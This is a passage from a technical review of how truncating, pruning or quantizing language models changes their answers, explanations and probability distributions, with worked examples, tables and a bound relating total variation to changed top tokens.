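Tasks ranked similarly by fragility under different kinds of damage. Within one model, the typical correlation between the rankings under two kinds of random damage was 0.90. The rankings under Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ had a correlation of 0.875 with the same model's random-damage ranking. Rankings were also similar across models for every method except GPTQ, where the correlation was only 0.095. For short answers, a task's fragility therefore seems to depend mostly on the task and its format.

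The best predictor of how early a task failed was the full model's answer margin, which Wang and Bagci measured as the average gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the most likely wrong one. Tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in every model, and the margin explained about 63% of the differences between tasks. Original accuracy was a weaker predictor in six of the seven models they compared. A model can be equally accurate on two tasks but have a much smaller margin on one of them.

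They offer a derivation of this link. Suppose a correct answer has margin m and the damage adds a random amount σξ, where σ grows with the damage. The answer stays correct while

m + σξ > 0

The chance of survival therefore depends only on the ratio of m to σ. The only way to combine this with the fitted formula is for fragility to follow a power law:

n ∝ (typical margin)^−β

In their data, β was close to 2, so halving the margin would make a task about four times as fragile. If damage left a model with 80% of its ability on the task with the larger margin, it would keep about 0.8⁴, or 41%, on the task with half that margin. They did this analysis after seeing the data, so it needs confirmation on new models.

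The survival condition resembles the earlier condition for truncation to change an answer, but the derivation assumes a random disturbance, whereas truncation removes a systematic contribution. The later layers may also have produced much of the margin. A small margin in the full model is therefore a reasonable warning that truncation may change an answer, but a large margin does not guarantee that the answer will stay the same.

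Arithmetic became more fragile with each additional number to add. Recall of well-known countries' capitals survived longest, while MMLU knowledge questions were more fragile than average, so different kinds of knowledge fail at different points. Among facts that the original model knew, those with rare answers were lost first. How often an answer appeared in a large body of text predicted survival for capitals and science questions, but barely did so for codes that the model could copy from the prompt.

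Wang and Bagci used these regularities to predict accuracy on twelve tasks after pruning or quantization, estimating the strength of the damage from four other tasks. The typical error was 11 to 12 percentage points, which missed their target of 10 but improved on the 20 to 21 they got by assuming that every task declined equally. The method is useful for guessing which scores will fall most, but too imprecise to replace testing.

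The order may not apply to layers removed from the end. A control experiment removed consecutive layers just before the last one. Only three models kept enough ability for the comparison, fewer than the planned five. The resulting order correlated with the order under noise at 0.54 in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.53 in Gemma-2-9B and −0.04 in Qwen2.5-7B. In the same models, the orders under different kinds of random damage correlated with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. Three models are too few to settle whether the usual order holds under truncation, but this experiment is the closest to truncation and gives little reason to expect that it does.

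The order did not extend to long answers either. Wang and Bagci tested four models on programming, instruction following, GSM8K with written reasoning, and function calling, where the model writes a command for another program. When they compared noise with Wanda pruning, only 10 of the 16 combinations of task and model kept roughly the same place in the order, fewer than the 75% they had required in advance. GSM8K became more fragile under Wanda in three of the four models. They did not test layer removal on these tasks, and they limit their main claims to short answers.

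### Why generation breaks sooner than multiple choice

Multiple-choice scores can understate the damage from removing layers, because the model can earn points by guessing and has to rank only a few options. Suppose the full model ranks the correct answer, "Paris", first, followed by "the", a different spelling of "Paris" and "France". A damaged model could rank all three above "Paris" and still choose correctly among Paris, Rome, Madrid and Berlin, but it would fail if it had to write the answer.

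The table shows the size of this effect in the four formats used by Wang and Bagci. It uses their typical fragility for each format to calculate how much ability would remain if the damage left half the ability intact when the model only has to choose.

| Format | Fragility relative to choosing | Ability remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among candidates | 1 | 50% |
| Write the bare answer | 1.5 | 35% |
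| Write it in JSON | 2.5 | 18% |
| Write it twice | 8 | 0.4% |

Much of the extra loss in the last two rows comes from errors in following the template. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in the write-twice format broke the template, and 79% of those still contained the correct answer. When Wang and Bagci counted any response containing the correct answer as correct, writing the answer twice was 1.9 times as fragile as choosing it, down from 8 times. Writing only the answer, with no template, was still about 1.45 times as fragile as choosing it, so producing an answer is harder than recognizing it.

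Longer answers add another difficulty, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose a shortened model agrees with the full model on 95% of tokens when both read the same text, and suppose its disagreements are independent. The chance that it reproduces an answer exactly is then:

| Length of answer | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 95% |
| 10 tokens | 60% |
| 50 tokens | 7.7% |
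| 100 tokens | 0.6% |

Real disagreements cluster, so this is only an illustration. Two models may agree on every token of an easy answer and diverge repeatedly on a hard one. If 90 of 100 answers matched exactly and the other ten matched on half their tokens, the agreement per token would still be 95%.

A different token does not always change the result. "So the total is 12" and "The total is therefore 12" are equally correct. But one wrong digit early in a calculation can make the rest of it wrong, even if the model makes no further mistakes. After the first difference, the two models also have different input text, so their agreement may fall below 95%.

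The number of tokens in an answer only partly explains these results. Gromov and colleagues had Llama-2-70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and its score still held until they had removed many layers. The model may have depended little on what it wrote, since its accuracy before any layers were removed was about 43% with written reasoning and 69% without. Shrestha and colleagues used arithmetic problems that needed only one token to answer, and models that had lost middle layers still failed them.

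Generation probably fails sooner than multiple choice for several reasons that vary by task. GSM8K requires correct calculations at many steps, each of which depends on what the model has already written, while MMLU requires one choice among four letters. A truncated model that keeps its MMLU score may have changed some of its answers, and the score gives little information about whether the model can still write a correct solution.

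## Whether explanations survive the removal of layers

A shortened model can give the same answers as the full model through a different mechanism, as in the Mary and John example. The closest evidence on whether the mechanisms match comes from models with only attention sublayers removed and from comparisons between different complete models.

### Explanations after attention removal

Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) say in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* that earlier work on pruned models had covered bias, safety and lie detection, but nobody had measured how removing layers affects explanations. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Qwen-3 4B and Qwen-3 8B. They removed up to 16 attention sublayers from each model, one at a time, starting with those whose input and output were most similar. They kept all the MLPs, so the change was much milder than truncation.

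The eight datasets covered multiple-choice questions, yes-or-no questions about a passage, classifying sentiment, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Tropeano and colleagues explained 200 answers per dataset with LIME and Kernel SHAP, which score how much each token of the prompt influences the answer. Both methods delete random sets of tokens, record how the model's confidence changes, and fit a linear model to the results. The two methods differ mainly in how much weight they give each altered prompt.

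Two measures test whether the model really depends on the highest-scoring tokens:

comprehensiveness = average of (confidence on the full prompt − confidence without the top tokens)

sufficiency = average of (confidence on the full prompt − confidence with only the top tokens)

The averages cover the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a review is positive. If its confidence averages 50% without the top tokens and 85% with only those tokens, comprehensiveness is 0.40 and sufficiency is 0.05.

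They also measured expected calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. They sorted predictions into ten bands by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its band. A model that is always 90% confident but right only 70% of the time has an error of 0.20.

The table shows four cases, with LIME as the explanation method. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions, TweetEval and Rotten Tomatoes test sentiment, and ARC Easy contains multiple-choice science questions.

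| Model and dataset | Attention sublayers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, BoolQ | 0 | 82.1% | 0.384 | 0.127 | 0.060 |
| | 1 | 82.0% | 0.088 | 0.349 | 0.059 |
| | 3 | 82.1% | 0.369 | 0.126 | 0.056 |
| Mistral 7B, TweetEval | 0 | 45.7% | 0.214 | 0.464 | 0.195 |
| | 9 | 45.5% | 0.310 | 0.251 | 0.326 |
| Llama-2 7B, Rotten Tomatoes | 0 | 62.3% | 0.092 | 0.128 | 0.080 |
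| | 1 | 78.0% | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.192 |
| Mistral 7B, ARC Easy | 0 | 80.9% | 0.266 | 0.155 | 0.077 |
| | 8 | 79.8% | 0.280 | 0.160 | 0.089 |

Removing one attention sublayer from Llama-3 hardly changed its accuracy on BoolQ, but the comprehensiveness of its explanations fell by more than three-quarters. Removing two more sublayers brought comprehensiveness almost back to its original value, so researchers can't assume that removing fewer sublayers does less damage to explanations.

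Lower confidence can account for part of such a fall. If the top tokens account for all of a model's logit gap between two answers, deleting them lowers its confidence to 50%. With a gap of 2, confidence starts at 88% and falls by 0.38. With a gap of 1, it starts at 73% and falls by only 0.23, even though the model depends on those tokens just as completely. In the BoolQ case, lower confidence can explain only part of the change. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, so it was within about 6 percentage points of 82% both before and after layers were removed. The rest of the change may have occurred because the pruned model came to depend on different tokens or on more of them, or because LIME became worse at finding the ones that mattered.

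On Rotten Tomatoes, Llama-2's accuracy rose by almost 16 percentage points after one removal, while comprehensiveness halved and calibration error more than doubled. Any gain in accuracy, including this one, also means that the model behaves differently from the full model.

Stable accuracy can also mean that a model has stopped distinguishing between inputs. On SST-2, another two-way sentiment dataset, Llama-2 scored 49.1% at 15 of the 16 levels of removal, which suggests that it gave the same answer for every input. Its comprehensiveness still ranged from 0.271 to −0.012. Such changes are weak evidence of how pruning affects explanations of a working model.

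The mismatch between accuracy and explanation quality depended heavily on the task. Tropeano and colleagues found that explanation quality changed erratically, without matching changes in accuracy, in 24 of 30 combinations of model, dataset and explanation method for sentiment tasks, but in none of the 30 for multiple-choice tasks. They suggest that confidence is noisier when a label is only one or two tokens long, because the noise averages out over longer labels. Interpretability researchers often choose tasks with one-token answers because they are simple to analyse, so the sentiment results are probably more relevant to them.

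Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure only whether an explanation of the pruned model fits the pruned model, so an explanation with perfect scores could still be wrong about the full model. Tropeano and colleagues compared the two models more directly by counting how many of the top 5, 10 or 20 tokens their explanations shared. For Mistral on ARC Easy, the LIME lists were nearly identical after one removal. In most combinations tested, the overlap shrank as more attention was removed.

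Someone reading the explanations would not notice the problem. Four annotators marked the words they considered relevant in a small sample of prompts, and the pruned models' explanations matched those words almost as well as the full models' did.

### Agreement on answers and agreement on reasons

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked when an open model can explain a closed one, whose internals researchers cannot inspect. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. For each BoolQ question, they recorded a model's log-odds, the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and used the resulting change in log-odds as that sentence's attribution.

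The measure of agreement is r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line function of the other's can predict. For the typical pair of models, r² was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. Repeated measurements gave an attribution r² of at least 0.913, so random variation does not explain the gap. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered the attribution r² to 0.168.

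The gap is less striking once the correct answer is held fixed:

| BoolQ questions | r² for predictions | r² for attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Over all questions, two competent models agree partly because both give high log-odds when the answer is "true" and low log-odds when it is "false". Among questions with the same answer, their predictions agree only if the models also share finer differences in confidence. Selecting questions that both models get right narrows the range of log-odds, which can lower r². Chlenski and colleagues present those last two rows only as a diagnostic. The results still show that agreement on answers is a poor guide to agreement on reasons, but they do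 not show that attributions always agree less than predictions.

For a truncated model with its original readout, the earlier margins m and m + c show why the two kinds of agreement can come apart. If deleting a sentence changes m by Δm and the later layers' contribution c by Δc, then, before the final normalisation:

attribution in the truncated model = Δm

attribution in the full model = Δm + Δc

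Predictions therefore depend on the value of c, but the difference in attributions depends only on how c changes. In the film-review example, the later layers always subtracted 2, so the models disagreed on reviews near the boundary but gave every sentence the same attribution.

The truncated and full models can also give the same answer with the same margin while depending on different parts of the input. Suppose both have a margin of 3 on a two-sentence review. Deleting the opening sentence lowers the truncated model's margin to 1, and deleting the closing sentence lowers it to 2.5. If the later layers add 1.5 when the opening is missing and subtract 1.5 when the closing is missing, the full model's margins are 2.5 and 1. The truncated model therefore depends mainly on the opening sentence, and the full model mainly on the closing one.

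Matching attention patterns would not show which sentence matters. In the comparison by Chlenski and colleagues, average attention to each sentence was similar across open models, with a typical r² of 0.904. But attention in one model predicted almost none of the variation in another's attributions (r² = 0.002). A truncated model has exactly the same attention patterns as the full model in every layer it keeps, so this match is not evidence that the two models answer for the same reasons.

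Explanations transferred better between models when one sentence contained most of the evidence. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to find the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o. Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time on the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, and 47% of the time on the rest. Selecting questions where Qwen was more confident did not improve its accuracy. A large margin in a truncated model may likewise be a poor sign that its explanation holds for the full model.

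### How attributions develop with depth

Chlenski and colleagues also applied the plain logit lens at every layer of five open models, using 500 BoolQ questions. This gives the attributions that each truncated version would produce with the full model's original readout.

Deleting a sentence changed the vector at the answer position, and this change reached roughly its final length within the first tenth of the layers. But the part of the change that affected the answer stayed small through the first half of the model and grew by a factor of 10 to 100 in the last 30% of layers. Since the length of the change stayed about the same, this growth came from the change turning towards the answer direction.

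In a model cut at 60% of its depth, almost every sentence could therefore look unimportant, even though deleting the sentence had already changed the model's activations substantially. The separation between questions with true and false answers also appeared almost entirely in the second half of the model. A learned readout might recover more at these depths. Chlenski and colleagues found that tuned lenses had little effect on their results, but they call the test exploratory, with one training run per lens and only a few depths.

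Attributions from different models barely agreed in the first 55% of the layers, where r² was at most about 0.08. r² rose sharply between 55% and 70% of the depth and reached about 0.40 at the output. These figures compare two models at the same relative depth, but a researcher who truncates a model needs to compare its attributions at layer k with its own at the last layer.

A truncated copy's remaining layers are identical to the original's, so if the cut comes late, its attributions will probably match the full model's better than those of a model from another family would. But the models that Chlenski and colleagues compared at the output all had their final layers. A copy cut halfway could match the original less well than another complete model does, so the typical r² of 0.451 is neither a lower nor an upper bound for truncation.

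### Self-repair

Ablation means disabling a component, usually by replacing its output with zeros or with its output on another prompt. Researchers judge the component's importance by how much worse the answer gets. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studies self-repair, which complicates this measure because later layers can make up for part of the loss.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. Their prompts asked for facts, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

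They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer's output should also disrupt the layers that use it. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. To find out why, they measured each later layer's direct effect before and after an ablation. When they ablated the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed more than usual, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less.

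This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network and might cause it to develop backups. McGrath and colleagues call these individual examples largely anecdotal, but the mismatch between direct and total effects appeared across the whole dataset.

In this invented example of how truncation affects such an experiment, component A is in layer 15 and the researcher cuts the model after layer 18. The numbers are contributions to the margin between the top answer and the competing answer, before the final normalisation.

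| Source of contribution | Normal run | A disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Component A | +3.0 | 0 |
| Everything else up to layer 18 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Attention in layer 20 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| MLP in layer 22 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| **Truncated model's margin** | **+2.0** | **−1.0** |
| **Full model's margin** | **+1.5** | **+0.6** |

Disabling A lowers the truncated model's margin by 3.0 and changes its answer. In the full model, the margin falls by only 0.9 and the answer stays the same. Working from the truncated model alone, the researcher would overstate the effect of losing A more than threefold. However, 3.0 is still A's direct contribution, which is the same in both models.

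Truncation can also make an ablation look less damaging than it is in the full model, for example when the removed layers include an MLP that amplifies a small signal from the ablated component. Researchers therefore cannot correct for truncation by assuming that it exaggerates every effect.

Truncation keeps the final normalisation, which can also offset some of the damage from disabling a component if doing so shortens the residual vector. This may matter little in practice. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted sentences from prompts, the effect of rescaling on the log-odds was only 6% to 16% as large as the direct change, and it opposed that change about half the time.

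### Which experiments need the discarded layers

Whether truncation affects an experiment depends mainly on whether the researcher measures the result in the model's answer or in the layers up to the cut. The table applies when both models receive the same input and intervention.

| Experiment | Result that truncation leaves unchanged | Result that depends on the later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | What a classifier can decode at or below the cut | Whether the full model uses that information |
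| Activation patching | The effect on an activation at or below the cut | The effect on the answer |
| Ablation | The effect on an activation at or below the cut | The effect on the answer, including self-repair |
| Gradient attribution | Gradients of an activation at or below the cut | Gradients of the answer's logit |
| Circuit search | A circuit that produces an activation at or below the cut | A circuit that produces the answer |

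Probing is the safest of these experiments if the claim is only about what information a layer contains. To show that the full model uses that information, the researcher has to change it and see whether the full model's answer changes.

**Activation patching** copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and replaces the layer-10 vector at "France" with the layer-10 vector at "Italy" from a run on "The capital of Italy is". If the copied vector encodes the country, the answer should move from "Paris" towards "Rome". But if the full model moves this information to the last position only in layer 20, a version cut after layer 15 would show no effect on the answer, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the vector at "Italy" didn't matter.

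One ablation result about the answer survives truncation: the ranking of lower components by their direct contribution to the margin. In a pre-norm model with its original readout, the cut changes these contributions only through the final normalisation, which rescales them all by the same factor. The ranking omits the later components and ignores any effect the lower ones have by changing the input to later layers.

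**Gradient attribution** scores a word by how strongly a small change in its embedding would affect the answer. The full model's gradient is the truncated model's gradient plus a term that passes through the later layers:

gradient of (m + c) = gradient of m + gradient of c

If changing a word raises m at a rate of 0.8 but lowers c at a rate of 1.1, the rate in the full model is their sum, −0.3, so the word counts towards the answer in the truncated model but against it in the full one. As with patching, a word can also have zero gradient in the truncated model because its information has not yet reached the answer position.

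**Circuit search** usually repeats ablation or patching and keeps the components whose removal changes the answer, so it can go wrong in the same ways. In the self-repair example, a search on the truncated model would mark A as essential, although the full model gives the same answer without it. The search could not find the attention in layer 20 that takes over when A is removed. It would also miss components that matter only because a removed layer uses their output.

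## Comparing the two models example by example

A researcher can check whether a shortened model makes the same decisions as the full model by running both on the same examples and comparing their answers one by one. Comparing accuracy scores is not enough, because two models can have the same accuracy while getting different examples wrong.

One experiment in *Sirius-Tiamat* tested Laya, an encoder that chooses among named options, without the top eight of its 28 layers. On 800 questions from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, its answers compared with the full model's as follows:

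| Change in the answer | Questions |
|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 53 |
| Wrong to right | 57 |
| One wrong answer to another | 84 |
| No change | 606 |

Cutting layers raised accuracy by half a percentage point but changed the answer on 194 questions, or 24%. The full model was right on only 37% of these questions and often had two options nearly tied, so its answers were easy to change. A trained output module with two transformer layers stayed above the cut, so strictly speaking the experiment removed interior layers rather than truncating the model.

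### Loyalty to the original model

In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed two measures of how closely a compressed BERT model imitates the original. One of them, label loyalty, is the share of examples on which the two models give the same label, or 1 minus the disagreement rate. It is calculated like accuracy, but with the original model's labels in place of the correct ones.

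Probability loyalty compares the probabilities that the two models give to all the labels:

probability loyalty = 1 − √(Jensen–Shannon divergence)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far each model's distribution lies from the average of the two. It is zero when the distributions are identical, which gives a probability loyalty of 1.

Xu and colleagues tested both measures on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

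| Version of BERT | Accuracy | Label loyalty | Probability loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 layers | 84.5% | 100% | 100% |
| First 6 layers, fine-tuned on the task | 81.1% | 87.7% | 84.9% |
| First 6 layers, trained to match the full model's probabilities | 81.1% | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| All 12 layers, stored at 8-bit precision | 80.7% | 89.6% | 80.8% |

Truncation and fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points but changed the label on 12.3% of examples. The two six-layer models were equally accurate, but the one trained on the full model's probabilities had higher label loyalty and probability loyalty. Of the three compressed models, the 8-bit model had the highest label loyalty and the lowest probability loyalty. A researcher who needs both labels and probabilities to match the full model's therefore has to measure both kinds of loyalty.

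A model with high label loyalty on ordinary examples could still respond differently from the original to altered ones. When Xu and colleagues ran an automated attack that replaces words until the model makes a mistake, accuracy fell to 8.1% for the original model, 4.4% for the truncated model, and 40.2% for the 8-bit model.

### Why gains and losses cancel

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found the same pattern in much larger models. Most of their experiments used quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. In one, a 4-bit version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model lost only 0.15 percentage points of accuracy on MMLU. Their figures imply that about one answer in ten changed, with 3.3% of all answers going from right to wrong, 3.1% from wrong to right, and 3.7% from one wrong answer to another.

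The damaged model gains almost as many correct answers as it loses, even though any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a wrong answer has to change to the one correct option. This may be because the original model was less sure of its wrong answers. On average, the probability of its leading option exceeded that of the runner-up by 0.72 when the model was right and by 0.435 when it was wrong.

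As a result, 14.6% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 6.0% of the right ones. Nearly half of the wrong answers that changed became correct, well above the third expected from random choice. Dutta and colleagues suggest this happens because the remaining options are not equally likely. The correct answer is probably often the model's second choice.

Dutta and colleagues also removed layers from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. MMLU accuracy hardly changed at first, but the share of answers that switched between right and wrong rose almost in proportion to the number of layers removed. They describe this as dropping the last layers, but they credit the method to Gromov and colleagues, who kept the final layer, so the experiment may not be a true truncation. It is still direct evidence that a model can move further from the original with each layer removed while its MMLU accuracy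 stays nearly flat.

The same cancellation can occur with generated answers. An 8-bit version of Llama-2-70B scored 54.3% on GSM8K, compared with 54.6% for the original, even though 14.3% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Perplexity can also hide changes, because it averages over tokens. Dutta and colleagues added random noise to the log-probabilities of a Llama 2 model. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 even with the most noise, while the share of tokens in a text that matched the model's top choice fell from 61.3% to 21.5%. The constant perplexity suggests that they didn't rescale the noisy probabilities to sum to 1, since rescaling would have raised it. The experiment therefore illustrates how errors cancel in an average, but it doesn't reproduce the effects of compression.

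### Two meanings of "flip"

Dutta and colleagues call a change between a right and a wrong answer a "flip". They leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, partly because long generated answers rarely match word for word and partly because users may care less about such changes. By this definition, Laya had 110 flips on the 800 questions. *Sirius-Tiamat* counts every change in the top option, which gives 194 changes.

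Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, also counts every change in the model's top choice, but at each token of a text. A flip rate of 5% here means that the two models prefer different tokens at one position in twenty, not that 5% of answers change between right and wrong.

Clearer names for the two measures are "correctness churn" for the one Dutta and colleagues use and "disagreement rate" for the other. Correctness churn is too narrow for interpretability work. If the full model wrongly answers "London" and the truncated model wrongly answers "Madrid", this example does not count as churn, but studying the truncated model cannot explain why the full model answered "London".

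The disagreement rate has a different weakness, because it counts all changes equally. Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B. Both changed nearly the same share of tokens on GSM8K, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8.

### Measuring drift in the probabilities

Felicio asked whether a measure of the distance between two probability distributions can predict how many top tokens will change. The study covers 802 altered copies of 19 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. There were nine kinds of alteration:

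- three ways of storing the weights at lower precision
- three ways of setting weights to zero
- lower precision in the key-value cache
- random noise in the weights
- removal of layers

All comparisons used teacher forcing, in which both models score the same fixed text, predicting each token from the ones before it. A disagreement at one position therefore cannot cause others by changing the later input. The texts were mostly the full model's own responses to prompts, along with some Wikipedia passages.

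Let p be the full model's probabilities for the next token and q the altered model's. Felicio computed three quantities at each position and averaged each over the text:

KL divergence = Σ p × log(p / q)

total variation = ½ Σ |p − q|

disagreement = 1 if the top tokens differ, 0 if they are the same

The sums run over the vocabulary. KL divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Total variation is the amount of probability that would have to move between tokens to turn one distribution into the other.

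Suppose the models give these probabilities after one of the Mary and John sentences:

| Next token | Full model | Altered model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.60 | 0.44 | −0.16 |
| John | 0.30 | 0.46 | +0.16 |
| All others | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Total variation is half of 0.32, or 0.16. The KL divergence is 0.6 × log(0.60 / 0.44) + 0.3 × log(0.30 / 0.46), or about 0.058 nats. The top token changes from "Mary" to "John", so disagreement at this position is 1.

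Low numerical precision can create false disagreements. When models compute their logits in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the top two tokens sometimes tie exactly. Felicio found such ties at about 1.2% of positions in the typical case and 6.2% at most, and therefore recalculated the final logits in 32-bit precision for every analysis that depended on margins.

### From total variation to changed tokens

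Across the 802 copies, the disagreement rate was close to the average total variation. The median ratio between them was 1.05, and 95% of copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. So an average total variation of 0.04 would usually mean that about 4% of top tokens changed.

A simplified case shows why the ratio might be near 1. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the full model's probability for the first is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across positions. If altering the model raises this probability by 0.02 everywhere, total variation is 0.02. The top token changes only where the probability was between 0.48 and 0.50, which is 2% of positions.

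Real models differ from this case in two ways that roughly offset each other. Near-ties are more common than an even spread would produce, which raises the ratio. Tokens outside the leading pair also gain and lose probability, which lowers the ratio by adding to total variation without changing which of the two leads. Felicio predicted the ratio to within a few percent by adding random noise to the full model's logits, so compression seems to affect margins much as random noise does.

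The ratio also stayed close to 1 in tests whose criteria Felicio had set in advance. On a new collection of Python programs, its median was between 0.98 and 1.05 in all eight models tested. In three models outside the main study, 37 of 38 compressed versions in realistic formats stayed within the expected range, although the ratio fell about 10% below 1 on code for one of them.

### Why KL divergence is harder to interpret

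For small changes, the share of examples where the two models' top tokens differ grows with the square root of KL divergence. KL has its minimum, zero, when the two distributions match, so near that point it grows with the square of the change in the logits. The margin between the top two tokens changes in direct proportion to the change in the logits. Doubling a small change therefore makes about twice as many top tokens differ, while KL quadruples.

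A large drop in KL can therefore come with a smaller drop in disagreement. Felicio compared Gemma 3 models trained to tolerate 4-bit storage with ordinary versions stored in the same format. The training cut KL to between 29% and 57% of the ordinary versions' value, but it cut the disagreement rate only to between 55% and 77% of theirs.

The square root also needs a multiplier:

disagreement rate ≈ κ × √KL

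Felicio found values of κ from 0.130 to 0.565, depending on the model and the text. An average KL of 0.04 nats, whose square root is 0.2, could therefore mean that anywhere from 2.6% to 11.3% of top tokens had changed. For a given model, changing the text changed κ by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6.

Most of this variation comes from averaging KL over tokens before taking the root. In the table, two texts have the same average KL, but in the second the models differ on only a tenth of the tokens.

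| Text | KL at each token | Average KL | Average of √KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 everywhere | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.4 at 10% of tokens, 0 elsewhere | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Text B would have about a third as many disagreements as text A, but average KL alone would not show the difference. GSM8K solutions resemble text B, because the model is almost certain of most tokens and a few uncertain ones account for most of the divergence. Uncertainty is spread more evenly in ordinary prose.

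KL and total variation can rank two copies differently from their disagreement rates, which matters when a researcher compares numbers from different reports. Felicio compared pairs of copies from different models and texts, counting only pairs whose disagreement rates differed by at least 10%. The copy with more changed tokens had the lower KL in 10.8% of pairs and the lower total variation in 1.3%. When the copies came from the same model and the same text, KL misordered only 0.2% of pairs. Dutta and colleagues also found that KL closely tracked correctness churn within one benchmark, MMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

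### What total variation guarantees

The ratio near 1 was observed for particular alterations, but Felicio also proves a bound that holds for any two models. If the top token changes at a position, total variation there is at least δ / 2, where δ, the full model's probability margin, is the gap between its two highest probabilities.

The proof has four steps:

1. Let a be the full model's top token and b the altered model's top token. The runner-up in the full model is at least as probable as b, so δ ≤ p(a) − p(b).
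2. The altered model prefers b, so q(b) − q(a) is zero or positive. Adding it to the right-hand side gives δ ≤ [p(a) − q(a)] + [q(b) − p(b)].
3. The first bracket is the probability that a loses and the second is the probability that b gains. Since both distributions sum to 1, the total lost by all falling tokens equals the total gained by all rising tokens, and each total equals the total variation. Neither bracket can be larger than that.
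4. Therefore δ ≤ 2 × total variation, which is the same as total variation ≥ δ / 2.

In the Mary and John example, δ is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, so the answer cannot change unless total variation reaches 0.15. At exactly 0.15, the altered model could give both names a probability of 0.45. The actual total variation was 0.16, just enough to make "John" the more probable answer.

Low total variation at a position guarantees that the two models give the same answer if the margin is large enough, but they can also agree when total variation is high. If the altered model gave "Mary" 0.95, "John" 0.03 and everything else 0.02, total variation would be 0.35 and the answer would still be "Mary".

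The bound also gives a limit for a whole text. Choose any threshold h. Positions with a margin below h might all change. At the others, a change requires total variation of at least h / 2, and if the average is T, no more than 2T / h of all positions can have a value that high. Hence:

disagreement rate ≤ share of positions with margin below h + 2T / h

If T is 0.02 and 10% of positions have a margin below 0.2, at most 10% + 20% = 30% of top tokens can change. The typical ratio would predict about 2%. The limit is loose because it allows for an alteration whose effect falls exactly where it can change the most top tokens. In Felicio's copies, the share of top tokens that changed was typically only 16% of the limit.

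Once T reaches 0.5, the limit is at least 100% for every h, so it rules nothing out. A researcher who can run both models should in any case count the disagreements directly, which takes no more computation than measuring total variation.

### Why truncated models may not fit the pattern

Only 24 of Felicio's 802 copies had layers removed. Layer removal was the only kind of alteration that differed significantly from the curve relating KL to disagreement, with about 5.5% fewer changed tokens than expected from the other kinds. The difference is small, but the removal method came from earlier work that removes layers with little effect on the residual stream, so the change to these copies was probably milder than a deep truncation.

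Felicio's main results cover KL divergences up to about 2 nats. At 2 nats, the altered model gives a typical token about 14% of the probability that the full model gives it. Heavy truncation with the original readout can produce larger divergences. Belrose and colleagues measured a bias equal to 2.8 to 3.5 nats at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, with the final layer kept, and the average KL at individual positions must be at least as large as this bias.

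The results for Laya give a stronger reason for caution. The table shows them for 1,494 examples, most of them similar to Laya's training data. The full model's accuracy was 87.3%.

| Top layers removed | Accuracy | Total variation | Decisions changed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 28 | 87.5% | 0.10 | 0.4% | 0.04 |
| 6 of 28 | 87.2% | 0.44 | 0.7% | 0.02 |
| 8 of 28 | 86.9% | 0.61 | 2.4% | 0.04 |
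| 10 of 28 | 85.5% | 0.67 | 5.1% | 0.08 |
| 14 of 28 | 43.3% | 0.69 | 56.1% | 0.81 |

Total variation was already high when the two models still made almost all the same decisions, and it barely rose between the last two rows, where most of the changes in decisions occurred. Rounding the same model's weights gave a median ratio of 0.92, so the small ratios come from removing layers and not from the encoder or the test.

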